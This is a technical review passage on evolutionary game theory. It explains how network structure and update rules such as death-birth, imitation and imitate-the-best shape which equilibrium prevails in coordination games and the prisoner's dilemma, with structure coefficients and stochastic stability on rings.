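Under all four rules, players sometimes copy a neighbour who earns less. The running example (S = −3, T = −1) shows how gentle the bias is. In the two arrangements compared earlier, the better-placed A-neighbour of a B-player with degree 4 earned 0 in the first and −4 in the second. With w = 0.01, the B-player's chances of switching to A when it revises are as follows. (Birth-death is missing because no player decides to revise under that rule.)

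| Rule | First arrangement | Second arrangement | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 49.7% | 49.2% | 50% |
| Imitation | 39.8% | 39.3% | 40% |
| Pairwise comparison | 25.0% | 24.8% | 25% |
| Imitate-the-best | 100% | 0% | – |

The second ring still matters, but under the first three rules it changes the chance of switching by half a percentage point or less.

### The graph as a change to the payoffs

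When copying is nearly random, neighbours quickly come to resemble each other, because every new strategy comes from next door. The population's overall share of A changes much more slowly, at a rate proportional to w. Ohtsuki and Nowak could therefore calculate the local pattern first and use it to work out the slow change. If a share x of the population plays A, the chance that a given neighbour of an A-player also plays A settles at

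((k − 2)x + 1)/(k − 1).

At an even split this is 2/3 for degree 4 and 4/7 for degree 8, against 1/2 when strategies are scattered at random.

The calculation uses pair approximation, which assumes that a player's strategy depends on its neighbour's strategy but not directly on the strategy of a player two steps away. The method suits infinite trees, which have no loops, and works well on large random regular graphs, where short loops are rare. It leaves out clustering and requires a degree of at least 3.

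Under each of the four rules, the share of A follows the replicator equation with one extra term, β:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[x + (1 − x)S − xT + β].

A constant factor, omitted here, affects only the speed. Ohtsuki and Nowak present the result as a change to the payoff matrix that adds β to A's payoff against B, subtracts β from B's payoff against A, and leaves the A-A and B-B payoffs unchanged. A game on a regular graph is then equivalent to a game with the modified matrix in a well-mixed population.

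| Rule | β |
|---|---|
| Death-birth | [1 − (T − S)/(k + 1)] / (k − 2) |
| Imitation | [1 − 3(T − S)/(k + 3)] / (k − 2) |
| Birth-death and pairwise comparison | [1 − (T − S)] / (k − 2) |

The 1 in each bracket is A's payoff against A minus B's payoff against B, and T − S is B's payoff against A minus A's payoff against B. All the rules give the first difference the same weight, but death-birth gives the second much less weight. As the degree rises, β approaches zero and the dynamics approach the ordinary replicator equation.

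The change can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Ohtsuki and Nowak give an example that pays 15 each for mutual cooperation and 8 each for mutual defection. When the players differ, the defector gets 16 and the cooperator gets nothing. Under death-birth updating at degree 3, the extra term is 3, so a cooperator facing a defector effectively earns 3 and the defector 13. In the resulting coordination game, cooperation takes over if more than 5/7 of the population starts with it, and defection takes over otherwise.

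In a game that is already a coordination game, the extra term moves the share of A needed for all-A to win, from x* to x* − β/(1 − S − T). In the running example x* is 60 per cent, and the formulas give these thresholds:

| Rule | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 50% | 54% | 57% | 60% |
| Imitation | 60% | 59% | 58% | 60% |
| Birth-death and pairwise comparison | 80% | 70% | 63% | 60% |

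Death-birth updating on a sparse graph helps the payoff-dominant strategy, imitation barely helps it, and the other two rules make its position worse.

### One number for each rule

From an even split, A wins if its threshold is below one half. Setting x to 1/2 in the replicator equation turns this into the condition (1 + S − T)/2 + β > 0. Under death-birth updating it simplifies to (k + 1) + (k − 1)S > (k − 1)T. Dividing by k − 1 gives

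σ + S > T, where σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1).

The same steps give σ = (k + 3)/(k + 1) for imitation and σ = 1 for birth-death and pairwise comparison. With σ = 1, the condition is ordinary risk dominance. A larger σ gives more weight to payoffs between players using the same strategy, and as σ grows without limit, the condition approaches payoff dominance.

| Rule | σ at degree 4 | σ at degree 8 |
|---|---|---|
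| Death-birth | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | 9/7 ≈ 1.29 |
| Imitation | 7/5 = 1.40 | 11/9 ≈ 1.22 |
| Birth-death and pairwise comparison | 1 | 1 |

In *Strategy selection in structured populations*, Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009) proved that a single structure coefficient of this kind exists for a much wider range of population structures than regular graphs. In their model, a player occasionally adopts a random strategy instead of copying, and A is favoured if it makes up more than half the population on average over the long run. Under weak selection, A's advantage is a weighted sum of the four payoffs. If the update rule treats the two strategies alike apart from their payoffs, swapping the labels A and B must reverse the result. The weights on the A-A and B-B payoffs must therefore have the same size, and so must the weights on the two mixed payoffs. Whether A is favoured then depends on the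 weights only through the ratio between these two sizes, which is σ. This ratio may depend on the network, the update rule, the population size and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs.

Ohtsuki and Nowak illustrate the effect of σ with a coordination game in which two A-players earn a each, two B-players earn 2 each, and in a mixed pair the A-player earns 0 and the B-player 1. All-A is the better outcome when a is above 2, but A is risk-dominant only when a is above 3. At degree 4, A has the larger basin of attraction once a exceeds 2.6 under death-birth updating and about 2.71 under imitation. When a is between about 2.71 and 3, both local copying rules therefore select the better equilibrium even though B is risk-dominant.

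The graph still has an effect when the value is 1. Ohtsuki and Nowak point out that under birth-death updating, B's basin of attraction in this game is always larger than in a well-mixed population. The graph moves the threshold away from one half, so it never changes which strategy has the larger basin.

### Rivals who play each other

All four rules produce the same clustering, so clustering alone cannot explain why σ differs. What differs is which players the rule compares.

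Under death-birth updating, an A-player and a B-player compete for a vacancy next to both of them. In an evenly split population on a graph of degree 4, each has three other neighbours, two of whom on average share its strategy. The vacated node is equally likely to have held either strategy, so the A-player averages 2.5 A-neighbours and 1.5 B-neighbours, and the B-player has the reverse. A is therefore ahead when 2.5 + 1.5S > 1.5T, which is the condition with σ = 5/3.

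Under pairwise comparison, the two rivals are neighbours. The A-player still has two A-neighbours and one B-neighbour, but its fourth neighbour is now the B-player it is compared with. Both players then have two neighbours of each kind, so A is ahead when 2 + 2S > 2T, which gives σ = 1. Clustering still gives each player more of its own kind among its other three neighbours, but having the rival as the fourth exactly cancels that advantage.

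Birth-death updating gives the same result for a less obvious reason. Individuals compete to reproduce across the whole population, but the offspring always replaces one of the parent's neighbours. The number of A-players therefore changes only when a strategy passes along a link between an A-player and a B-player, and the fitter of the two is more likely to pass on its strategy.

Imitation mixes the two kinds of comparison. At degree 4, competition between two neighbours with different strategies is twice as frequent as competition between the revising player and a neighbour with a different strategy. Adding the two conditions in that proportion gives 7 + 5S > 5T, so σ = 7/5.

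Copying alone therefore does not make structure matter. Clusters form only if players copy their neighbours, and clustering gives an advantage only if the rule compares players who do not play each other. *Calculating Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* treats *global updating*, in which players interact locally but compete with the whole population to reproduce. If new strategies can also appear anywhere on a large fixed graph, no clusters form, and the outcome is the same as in a well-mixed population.

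### Cooperation when the benefit exceeds k times the cost

Researchers first found these effects in a simple prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators pay a cost c per neighbour to give each one a benefit b, and defectors do neither. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) showed that under death-birth updating and weak selection, natural selection favours cooperation in a large population when b/c > k.

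Under death-birth updating, a cooperator competing for a vacant node has, on average, one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than a competing defector has, whatever the overall share of cooperation. The cooperator therefore receives one extra b but bears a cost of c for each of its k neighbours, so it has the higher payoff when b exceeds kc. Under birth-death updating, the defector is linked to its cooperating rival and receives a b from it, which cancels the cooperator's advantage. The cooperator then has no extra benefit to offset its cost of kc, and selection never favours cooperation.

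Under imitation, the ratio of benefit to cost, b/c, must exceed k + 2, where k is the number of neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues explain that defectors at the edge of a cluster earn more than cooperators there, so they are less likely to switch when the rule includes a player's own income. With four neighbours, the benefit must exceed four times the cost under death-birth and six times under imitation. With eight, the thresholds are eight and ten. Experimenters later tested the death-birth rule with people.

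The same rule is a special case of σ + S > T. Normalising this prisoner's dilemma gives T − S = (b + c)/(b − c), so Tarnita and colleagues could convert any critical ratio into a structure coefficient:

σ = (critical b/c + 1)/(critical b/c − 1).

A critical ratio of k gives (k + 1)/(k − 1), and one of k + 2 gives (k + 3)/(k + 1). The critical ratio for cooperation on a network therefore also determines which equilibrium weak selection favours in a coordination game on that network. In the running example, where T − S is 2, weak selection favours A on any network whose critical ratio is below 3.

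These formulas assume that the population is much larger than the degree. For a regular graph with N players of degree k, Tarnita and colleagues give the critical ratio under death-birth updating as (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). With 100 players of degree 8, the critical ratio is about 9.3 instead of 8. If each player is connected to at least half the population, no ratio is high enough.

### Far smaller than the effect of copying the best

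For the running example, the death-birth formula favours A below degree 3, gives a tie at degree 3 and favours B above it. The imitation formula favours B at every degree from 3 upwards. In the simulations of imitate-the-best on the same game, every run at degrees from 4 to about 20 ended in all-A.

The two effects also fade at different speeds as degree increases. With T fixed at −1, selection favours A under the death-birth formula when S is above −2 − 2/(k − 1). This boundary is −2.67 at degree 4, −2.29 at degree 8 and −2.11 at degree 20. Its distance from the well-mixed value of −2 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. Under imitate-the-best, the boundary was still below −3 at degree 20.

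The weak-selection formulas therefore give the right direction of structure's effect for rules that compare several neighbours, but not its size under imitate-the-best. They depend on average incomes, whereas imitate-the-best is a form of strong selection, driven by the A-players who happen to earn the most.

### Does σ = 1 explain proportional imitation?

Proportional imitation resembles pairwise comparison, since a player looks at one random neighbour under both. This similarity means that σ = 1 might explain why populations using proportional imitation changed equilibrium at T = S + 1 in Raducha and San Miguel's simulations, whatever the degree.

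Part of the inference is sound. Proportional imitation in effect compares linked rivals by their average incomes. Pairwise comparison does the same when selection is weak, so the cancellation described above can occur under both rules.

However, the proofs do not apply to proportional imitation. Tarnita and colleagues assume that the probability of each change varies smoothly with payoffs near w = 0, but under proportional imitation the probability of copying has a kink at w = 0, where it starts to rise from zero. In addition, the clustering in the formula comes from random copying between players with equal incomes, which is common under pairwise comparison but never happens under proportional imitation.

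The difference matters at the start of a run. On a graph of degree 8 with strategies scattered at random, an A-player facing a B-rival has on average 3.5 A-neighbours and 4.5 B-neighbours, and the B-rival has the reverse. The first revisions then favour A only if 7/9 + S > T, a stricter condition than risk dominance. The final boundary in the simulations was nevertheless T = S + 1, which requires clustering to develop during play to about the level that random copying would produce, a plausible explanation that needs checking.

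Varying the starting share would be a better test, because every run on fixed networks in that study began from an even split. If proportional imitation behaves like pairwise comparison, its threshold in the running example should be about 70 per cent A at degree 4, compared with 60 per cent in a well-mixed population. A population starting with 65 per cent A would then reach all-B on the degree-4 network and all-A on the complete graph. Runs starting from an even split would miss this effect of degree, because 50 per cent is below both thresholds.

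### How many neighbours a player consults

Many rules lie between pairwise comparison and imitation. Suppose each player on a graph of degree 4 samples some of its neighbours and gives its own income the same weight as each of theirs. Counting pairs of rivals as before gives σ = 1 with one neighbour sampled, 11/9 with two, 4/3 with three and 7/5 with all four. Sampling more neighbours raises σ because a larger share of the comparisons is between two neighbours.

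If the player ignores its own payoff, it only compares neighbours with each other, and σ is 5/3 whether it samples two, three or four of them. In *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive that σ does not depend on the number of neighbours sampled, for ordinary networks of any degree. The exception is a player that samples only one neighbour, which has nothing to compare and so copies at random.

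They mainly study games played in groups, where a player may belong to several groups and can consult peers from one or more of them. They find that the effect of the update rule depends only on what they call information diversity, the probability that two randomly chosen peers among those consulted come from different groups. Higher information diversity always favours cooperation. Consulting two peers in each of four groups has the same effect as consulting three in each of five, because both give an information diversity of 6/7.

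In the linear public goods game, members' contributions are multiplied by a factor and shared equally within the group. If everyone belongs to three groups of three and consults peers from only one group, cooperation needs a factor above 3 under Lin and colleagues' formula. At a factor of 3, a contributor already gets back its whole contribution, so there is no dilemma left. If players instead consult one peer from each of several groups, a factor of about 2.14 is enough. Peers in the same group share the same public good, so comparing their payoffs hides much of the benefit of cooperation, similar to comparing linked rivals in two-player games.

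Populations can also mix the two rules. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025) study a process in *Mixed updating in structured populations* in which each step is death-birth with probability δ and birth-death otherwise. They cite a result by Zukewich and colleagues that cooperation on a regular graph then requires b/c > k/δ. The conversion above gives σ = (k + δ)/(k − δ). At degree 8, using each rule half the time instead of death-birth alone doubles the required ratio from 8 to 16 and lowers σ from 1.29 to 1.13.

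Brewster and colleagues prove that on a regular graph, a single mutant with no advantage or disadvantage takes over with probability 1/N for every δ, wherever it starts. Their own theorems do not cover games, but this result implies that the difference between the two rules in games on regular graphs must come from how income enters the competition.

### Degree and the stability of conventions

Under birth-death updating, σ = 1 at every degree, but degree can still determine whether a convention survives. This is because σ compares A's chance of taking over a B-population with B's chance of taking over an A-population, without showing whether either chance is high.

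Under Ohtsuki and colleagues' formula, a single A-player in a large population has a better than random chance of taking over when T < 1 + S(2k − 1)/(k + 1). With S = −1/2 and T = 1/4, the condition holds at degree 4 and fails at degree 8. Although A is risk-dominant in this game at every degree, selection favours a lone A-player only where neighbourhoods are small.

Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, extend the analysis to three strategies under birth-death updating. They count a strategy as stable if its users are fitter than the mutants and each type of mutant is less likely to take over than it would be without selection. They used populations of 11 to 200 players, with ten mutants divided between the two other strategies. In their coordination game, all three strategies would be stable in an infinite well-mixed population, but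 below a critical degree only the one with the highest payoff against itself was stable. They infer that a cluster of dissenters can overturn an established convention when people have few neighbours. Their figures cover only one set of payoffs for this game, in which the strategy with the highest payoff against itself is also risk-dominant, so it is unclear how often it would remain the only stable one if it were not.

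### Networks with unequal degrees

Average degree is a poor guide to σ when degree varies a lot. Tarnita and colleagues found that σ = 1 under death-birth updating on a star, where one hub is linked to everyone else, for any population of three or more. On a large ring, σ is close to 3, although the average degree is about 2 on both networks. Nowak and colleagues report that simulations suggest the average degree can sometimes replace k in the formula when degrees vary less.

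*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) gives an exact method for any network. The method traces two players' strategies back through the chain of copying until they reach a common source. The expected time this takes, called the coalescence time, equals the expected meeting time of two random walks that start at the two players. The longer it is, the less likely the two players are to share a strategy.

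Under death-birth updating, a cooperator competes with players two steps away. Its benefits come from players one step away, and its rival's come from players three steps from the cooperator. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average coalescence times for players one, two and three random-walk steps apart. Selection favours cooperation when b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂, so the critical ratio b/c is t₂/(t₃ − t₁) if t₃ is larger than t₁. Solving a set of linear equations gives these times for any network.

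The method also covers links of unequal strength. If everyone is tied much more strongly to one partner than to anyone else, the critical ratio approaches 1 as those ties strengthen, and σ grows without bound under Tarnita and colleagues' conversion. With sufficiently strong pairs, weak selection would therefore favour the payoff-dominant strategy in any given coordination game, however risky that strategy is.

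### Rules that use only one's own income

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, studied players who ignore other players' payoffs. Each player has a fixed aspiration, a payoff it hopes to reach, and is more likely to switch strategy the further its own payoff falls below it. Under weak selection, σ is exactly 1 on every network in which each player has at least one neighbour and nobody plays against itself. This holds even if links differ in strength and players differ in their aspirations and in how sharply they respond to a shortfall.

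When nobody copies, nearly random switching creates no clusters, so each neighbour is equally likely to play A or B whatever the player does. A player therefore expects (1 + S)/2 per game from A and T/2 from B. Comparing these two payoffs is Harsanyi and Selten's test for risk dominance. Simulations with 1,000 players on random, regular and scale-free networks (where a few players have very many connections) matched the prediction.

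Zhou and colleagues also examined all 112 connected networks of six players. When players responded to incomes in different ways, the payoff at which A became favoured stayed the same under aspiration rules but changed under imitation, even if only one of the six imitators responded differently.

Best response also ignores other players' incomes, but the proof for aspirations does not cover it. That proof depends on neighbouring strategies being independent, and under best response they quickly become correlated because players react fully to their neighbours.

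It also depends on players having the same aspiration whichever strategy they use. If B-players aspire to more than A-players, they are disappointed more often, and the condition for A to prevail becomes 1 + S > T − 2D, where D is the difference in aspirations. In the running example, A prevails on any of these networks if B-players aspire to at least half a unit more per game than A-players.

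## Players on a ring: best response against copying the best neighbour

Economists have mostly studied players who follow their update rule exactly apart from very rare mistakes, which is the opposite of weak selection. One of their standard networks is a ring, where each player plays the k nearest players on each side. In this section k counts the neighbours on one side only, so a player's degree is 2k.

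The main example is a game in which two A-players get 1 each and two B-players get 0.7 each. When an A-player meets a B-player, the A-player gets 0 and the B-player gets 0.5. Players get more when everyone plays A than when everyone plays B, but B is risk-dominant because A is the better reply only if more than 7/12 (about 58 per cent) of a player's neighbours play A. In normalised form the game has S = −7/3 and T = −2/3. Since everyone on a ring has the same degree, the results are the same in either form.

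### Counting mistakes in a well-mixed population

Without mistakes, a population that reaches all-A or all-B stays there, and its starting point determines which one it reaches. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) removed this dependence on history by giving every player a small probability ε, in each period, of mistakenly choosing a strategy that its update rule does not prescribe. Occasionally, enough players make mistakes together to move the population from one equilibrium to the other.

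In a population of 101 best-responders who all play each other, starting from all-B, 59 players must switch by mistake before the others prefer A. Starting from all-A, 42 mistakes are enough for the remaining A-players to start switching to B. The probabilities of these two events are proportional to ε^59 and ε^42, where ε is the mistake rate. As ε shrinks, the first event becomes ever rarer relative to the second, so the population spends almost all its time at all-B. A state with this property is called stochastically stable.

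The same count works for any coordination game in a large well-mixed population. More than half the players must make mistakes to upset the risk-dominant equilibrium, while fewer than half are enough to upset the other.

The players in the 1993 model are in effect imitators, but Sandholm showed that the risk-dominant equilibrium is also stochastically stable when players are true best-responders. With 101 imitators, leaving all-B takes 60 mistakes instead of 59, and leaving all-A still takes 42. Both rules therefore select B in a well-mixed population, so the well-mixed case is a fair benchmark for both rules on the ring.

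### Best response on the ring

*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) studies best-responders who play only the people near them. Each player has k neighbours on each side and prefers B whenever at least half of its neighbours play B. If k adjacent players switch to B by mistake, the A-player next to either end of the group has k B-neighbours out of 2k, so it switches too. The next A-player is then in the same position, and B can spread around the whole ring with no further mistakes.

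The original k players may want to return to A, because each has only k − 1 B-neighbours. But players revise at random times, so there is always some chance that the group grows before it shrinks. Once it has k + 1 members, each has at least k B-neighbours, so none will switch back.

Leaving all-B is much harder. B spreads back from any k + 1 adjacent B-players who remain, so the mistakes must break up every such group. Weidenholzer puts the minimum number of mistakes at N/(k + 1), rounded down, where N is the number of players. All-B is therefore stochastically stable when N is above (k + 1)². With 101 players and k = 2, two mistakes can take the ring from all-A to all-B, but going back takes at least 33.

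The ring thus selects the same equilibrium as the well-mixed population, but reaches it much sooner. The expected time to reach all-B is of order (1/ε)^m, where m is the number of mistakes needed. With ε = 0.01 and k = 2, that is of order 10⁴ periods on a ring of any size. A well-mixed population of 101 players needs 42 mistakes, so the expected time is of order 10⁸⁴ periods. With 1,001 players, it needs 417 mistakes.

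When convergence is this slow, the long-run prediction for a large well-mixed population has little practical meaning. Weidenholzer repeats Kandori and colleagues' example of the QWERTY keyboard. Many people consider it inefficient, but it has too many users for individuals switching independently to displace it. Ellison concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines play in large populations with uniform matching, but that evolutionary forces may determine it when people interact with a few neighbours.

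The network can affect the outcome as well as the speed. Suppose that 90 per cent of 1,000 best-responders start with A, scattered at random, and nobody makes mistakes. In a well-mixed population they all end up playing A, since 90 per cent is well above the 58 per cent threshold. A ring with k = 1 starts with about ten pairs of adjacent B-players. These pairs never switch to A, and B spreads from them until everyone plays it. Best-responders reach the same equilibrium on both networks if they start from an even split, or in the long run if they make mistakes, but without mistakes some starts lead to different equilibria.

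### Why the ring's prediction is more robust

Counting mistakes assumes that every mistake is equally likely, and Weidenholzer shows that the well-mixed result changes easily without that assumption. If players are more careful when everyone is playing A, the better-paying strategy, and make mistakes there with probability ε² instead of ε, each mistake out of all-A counts double. For the 101 players above, leaving all-A then takes the equivalent of 84 ordinary mistakes, compared with 59 for leaving all-B, so the population now selects A.

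On the ring with k = 2, the same change raises the number of mistakes needed to leave all-A from 2 to 4, still far below 33. Weidenholzer credits Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi with the general argument that a strategy able to spread from a small group wins under almost any pattern of mistakes if the population is large enough. Starting the group takes a fixed number of mistakes, while the number needed to dislodge the strategy everywhere grows with the population.

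Weidenholzer credits Kim and Wong with identifying a second weakness of the well-mixed model, which appears when the game gains a third strategy that no sensible player would choose. If meeting someone who uses it hurts B-players much more than A-players, a single player who tries it by mistake can make A the best reply for everybody else. On a ring, only that player's neighbours react, and B then spreads back from the rest of the population.

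### Copying the best with one neighbour on each side

Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2006), in *Imitation, local interactions, and efficiency*, kept Ellison's ring but replaced best response with imitate-the-best. Each player sees only the incomes of the 2k players it plays against.

With k = 1, suppose two adjacent players in an all-B population switch to A by mistake. Each has one A-neighbour and one B-neighbour, so it earns 1. Its B-neighbour earns 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, so both players copy their B-neighbours and switch back to B. B-players further away earn 1.4, but the two players observe only their immediate neighbours.

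Three adjacent A-players keep playing A. The middle one earns 2, the most anyone can earn, and the two at the ends copy it. The B-player on each side of the group does not switch, because it earns 1.2 and sees an A-player earning only 1. The group therefore stays at three until someone makes another mistake.

Groups of B-players are slightly easier to establish. Two adjacent B-players in an all-A population earn 1.2 each, while the nearest A-players earn 1, so the pair survives. These A-players also keep their strategy, since each has an A-neighbour earning 2. A single mistake may be enough, depending on how players break ties, because a lone B-player earns 1, the same as both its neighbours.

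Once groups of both kinds exist, a single mistake can move a border one step in either direction, and the border stays there until the next mistake. Crossing the ring takes many mistakes, but they can happen one at a time. Ellison's later method for counting mistakes allows for such stepwise change. He illustrated it with a mouse evolving into a bat, which happens much faster if the halfway creature can survive. The first step therefore determines which equilibrium is stochastically stable. Leaving all-A takes at most two simultaneous mistakes and leaving all-B takes three, so it is all-B, as in the well-mixed population.

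### Two neighbours on each side

With k = 2 the result reverses. Suppose four adjacent players in an all-B population switch to A by mistake.

| Player | A-neighbours | B-neighbours | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of the two middle A-players | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A-player at the end of the group | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First B-player outside the group | 2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Second B-player outside | 1 | 3 | 2.6 |
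| B-players further away | 0 | 4 | 2.8 |

The first B-player outside the group can see one of the middle A-players, two places away. That player earns 3, more than any B-player can earn, so the B-player switches to A. A best-responder in its place would keep B, because it would earn 2.4 with B and 2 with A. The switch lengthens the group, and the next B-player now sees an A-player earning 3 or more, so A spreads around the ring without another mistake.

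B cannot spread back in the same way. However long a run of B-players is, the B-player at its edge sees an A-player earning 3 if the neighbouring run of A-players has at least four members. To leave all-A for good, mistakes must break up every run of four A-players, which takes at least N/4 mistakes, rounded up. With 101 players, that means at least 26 mistakes, compared with four to leave all-B. All-A is stochastically stable if N/4 exceeds 4, that is, if N is above 16.

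For general k, the run of four A-players becomes a run of 2k, and the population condition becomes N > 4k². Imitators on this ring select the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it spreads from a small group, just as the safe equilibrium does among best-responders.

### How large must the neighbourhood be?

A B-player earns u against another B-player and v against an A-player, while an A-player still earns 1 against another A-player and 0 against a B-player. A B-player plays against every A-player it can see, so each of those A-players has at least one B-neighbour and earns at most 2k − 1 in total. Where a long run of A-players meets a long run of B-players, the first B-player sees an A-player k places away that earns exactly 2k − 1.

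Weidenholzer compares 2k − 1 with the income of the B-player at the border itself, which has k neighbours of each kind and earns k(u + v). In his survey's account of the 2006 result, A is therefore selected in a large population when

k ≥ 1 / (2 − u − v).

This comparison is correct when v is at least as large as u. If B-players earn more against each other than against A-players, however, those deeper inside the B-run earn more than the one at the border. The border player can see one of them, k places away, with only B-neighbours and an income of 2ku. For A to spread, 2k − 1 must exceed that income too, which requires

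k > 1 / (2 − 2u).

In the game used so far, u is 0.7 and v is 0.5. The survey's formula gives a threshold of 1.25 and the stricter formula gives 1.67, so under both, A spreads when k is 2 or more.

The choice of formula matters in other games. With u = 0.85 and v = 0.6, all-B is stochastically stable at k = 2, although the survey's threshold of 1.82 implies that k = 2 is enough for all-A. If four adjacent players choose A in an all-B population, the middle two earn 3, but the players at the ends see a B-player earning 0.6 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.15 and switch back to B. Leaving all-B takes five mistakes. By contrast, four adjacent B-players survive in an all-A population, because the middle two earn 3.15 and the best A-player that the group can see earns 3. Their group can then grow one mistake at a time. The stricter condition guarantees all-A from k = 4.

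The stricter condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, since A could also spread through the population one mistake at a time. Both formulas support the survey's broader conclusion that every coordination game has some neighbourhood size above which a large enough population of imitators selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

### Safe, efficient, then safe again

On a ring of fixed size, the condition N > 4k² fails once k is large enough. When every player's neighbourhood includes everyone else, the ring is a complete graph and the benchmark result holds again. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer therefore state that the payoff-dominant equilibrium can be the only one selected if interactions are neither global nor limited to immediate neighbours. The sequence for the main example, with 1,001 players, is as follows.

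| Neighbours on each side | Stochastically stable state under imitate-the-best |
|---|---|
| 1 | all-B |
| 2 to 15 | all-A, by the condition N > 4k² |
| 16 to 21 | all-A, by a tighter count |
| 22 to 499 | not settled by either count |
| 500 (complete graph) | all-B |

The tighter count is possible because A can often spread from a run shorter than 2k. No B-player in this game can earn more than 1.4k. In a run of m A-players, with m no larger than 2k, the middle members earn m − 1, and A spreads once m − 1 exceeds 1.4k. At k = 10, a run of 16 is enough instead of 20, so the population needs to exceed only 16², or 256, instead of 400.

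Simulations also suggest that the original condition is stricter than necessary. *Imitation, network size, and efficiency* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi, 2021) reports more than 100,000 simulations on rings. The efficient equilibrium prevailed in many cases that violated the condition, though its share of outcomes fell gradually as cases got further from meeting it.

### Does a larger radius help or hurt?

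Published summaries of the 2006 result appear to contradict each other. Weidenholzer concludes that efficient conventions are easier to establish in larger neighbourhoods. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, write that a larger radius favours risk dominance. Weidenholzer describes the change from the safe to the efficient convention at small k, with the population as large as necessary. The later summary fits the change back to the safe convention when k becomes large relative to a fixed population.

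The later study's simulations mostly cover that second change. In about 1.12 million runs with the same payoffs as in the main example, larger interaction neighbourhoods reduced the time spent at all-A relative to all-B. But the rings had only 20 to 60 players, and k ranged up to nearly half that number. With 60 players, k could be as high as 29, while N > 4k² holds only up to k = 3. Only about one draw in twelve across the full sampled range had k of at least 2 and a population large enough to meet the condition, so the first change, between k = 1 and k = 2, could hardly affect the overall trend.

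These runs also differ from the theory's long-run limit, in which the starting point should make no difference. Each player made mistakes with a probability of 1 to 10 per cent, and the starting point still mattered after 200,000 rounds. Populations that started with a majority of A-players spent 74 per cent of their coordinated time at all-A, compared with 37 per cent for those that started with a minority.

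Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also varied how often neighbours played each other, and more frequent play again favoured B. An extreme case is a 1996 model by Robson and Vega-Redondo, which Weidenholzer describes in a simplified form. The population is well-mixed, but in each round every player meets only one randomly chosen partner. Everyone can then copy the highest earner in the population. If two players switch to A by mistake and happen to meet, they earn 1 each, more than anyone else, and the whole population may copy them. Leaving all-A takes mistakes by half the population, because a single surviving pair of A-players can restore all-A.

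Averaging explains the contrast with Kandori and colleagues' result. When everyone plays everyone, each player's payoff is averaged over the whole population, so a few A-players among many B-players all do badly, but when each player has only one partner, some A-players can do very well by luck, just as they can on a sparse random network.

### Copying the strategy with the best average

Under imitate-the-best, players consider only the highest income they can see. In some other models, players compare the average incomes of the A-players and B-players they can see, themselves included, which changes what happens on the ring. Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked used such a rule in their 1998 study of altruists on a ring, where players faced a prisoner's dilemma with their nearest neighbours. According to Weidenholzer, they found that the players reached cooperative outcomes in the long run.

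Cooperation can spread in a normalised prisoner's dilemma with S = −0.2, T = 1.2 and k = 1. At the edge of a long run of cooperators, the last cooperator earns 0.8 and the first defector earns 1.2. The next defector has only defectors as neighbours and earns 0. Counting its own payoff, the first defector sees cooperators averaging 0.8 and defectors averaging 0.6, so it switches to cooperation. The last cooperator has a neighbour earning 2, so the cooperators it sees, including itself, average 1.4. This is more than the defector's 1.2, so it keeps cooperating.

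Cooperation spreads until the remaining groups of defectors are very small. Two defectors between groups of cooperators each earn 1.2, and neither has a poorer defector as a neighbour, so they persist. Under imitate-the-best, cooperation would not spread, because the defector at the boundary earns 1.2 and the cooperator next to it earns only 0.8.

Averaging can help the payoff-dominant strategy in coordination games for the same reason. Chen, Chow and Wu (2013), in *Imitation, local interaction, and coordination*, studied averaging with two neighbours per player. They found that under some conditions the payoff-dominant equilibrium can survive in the long run or the two strategies coexist. Otherwise, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the only long-run outcome. Suppose B earns 0.9 against A and only 0.3 against itself. The B-player at a border sees two B-players, itself and its neighbour, who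 average 0.9. It also sees the last A-player, who earns 1, so it switches and A advances. In the main example, B earns more against itself than against A, so the two B-players average 1.3 and the border does not move.

Nearest-neighbour rings can also produce poor outcomes when the safer equilibrium has the higher payoff. Chen, Chow and Wu (2012), in *Imitation, local interaction, and efficiency*, returned to the 2006 model but assumed that one equilibrium was both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant. With immediate neighbours only, the long-run outcome could be that equilibrium, the other one, or some mixtures of the two strategies.

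### Why degree has a different effect on random networks

On the random networks that Raducha and San Miguel simulated, adding links beyond a degree of about 20 hurt A under imitate-the-best. On a large ring, adding links helps A because the first B-player at a border can see further into the A-run, where incomes are higher. The best-earning A-player visible to that B-player earns 2k − 1 out of a possible 2k, which is 50 per cent of the maximum at k = 1, 75 per cent at k = 2 and 95 per cent at k = 10. B-players in the main example can reach 70 per cent.

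A random network has no comparable border. Suppose that in a network of degree 4, one player and all its neighbours play A while everyone else plays B. If those neighbours share no other neighbours, each has only the first player as an A-neighbour and earns 1. The B-players next to them earn 2.6, so no B-player switches to A. The five A-players survive but cannot spread, whereas four adjacent A-players on a ring of the same degree take over the population.

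The difference comes from how many links lead out of a group of A-players. A run of A-players on the ring with k = 2 has six links to outsiders, however long it grows. On a random network of degree 4, where short loops are rare, a small connected group of n A-players usually has 2n + 2 links to outsiders, so its members average fewer than two A-neighbours each.

The random-network simulations also began from an even split between A and B, which on a sparse network already includes many A-players with mostly A-neighbours. The ring results concern a few A-players who appear by mistake in an all-B population. On a sparse random network, such a small group would usually fail to spread.

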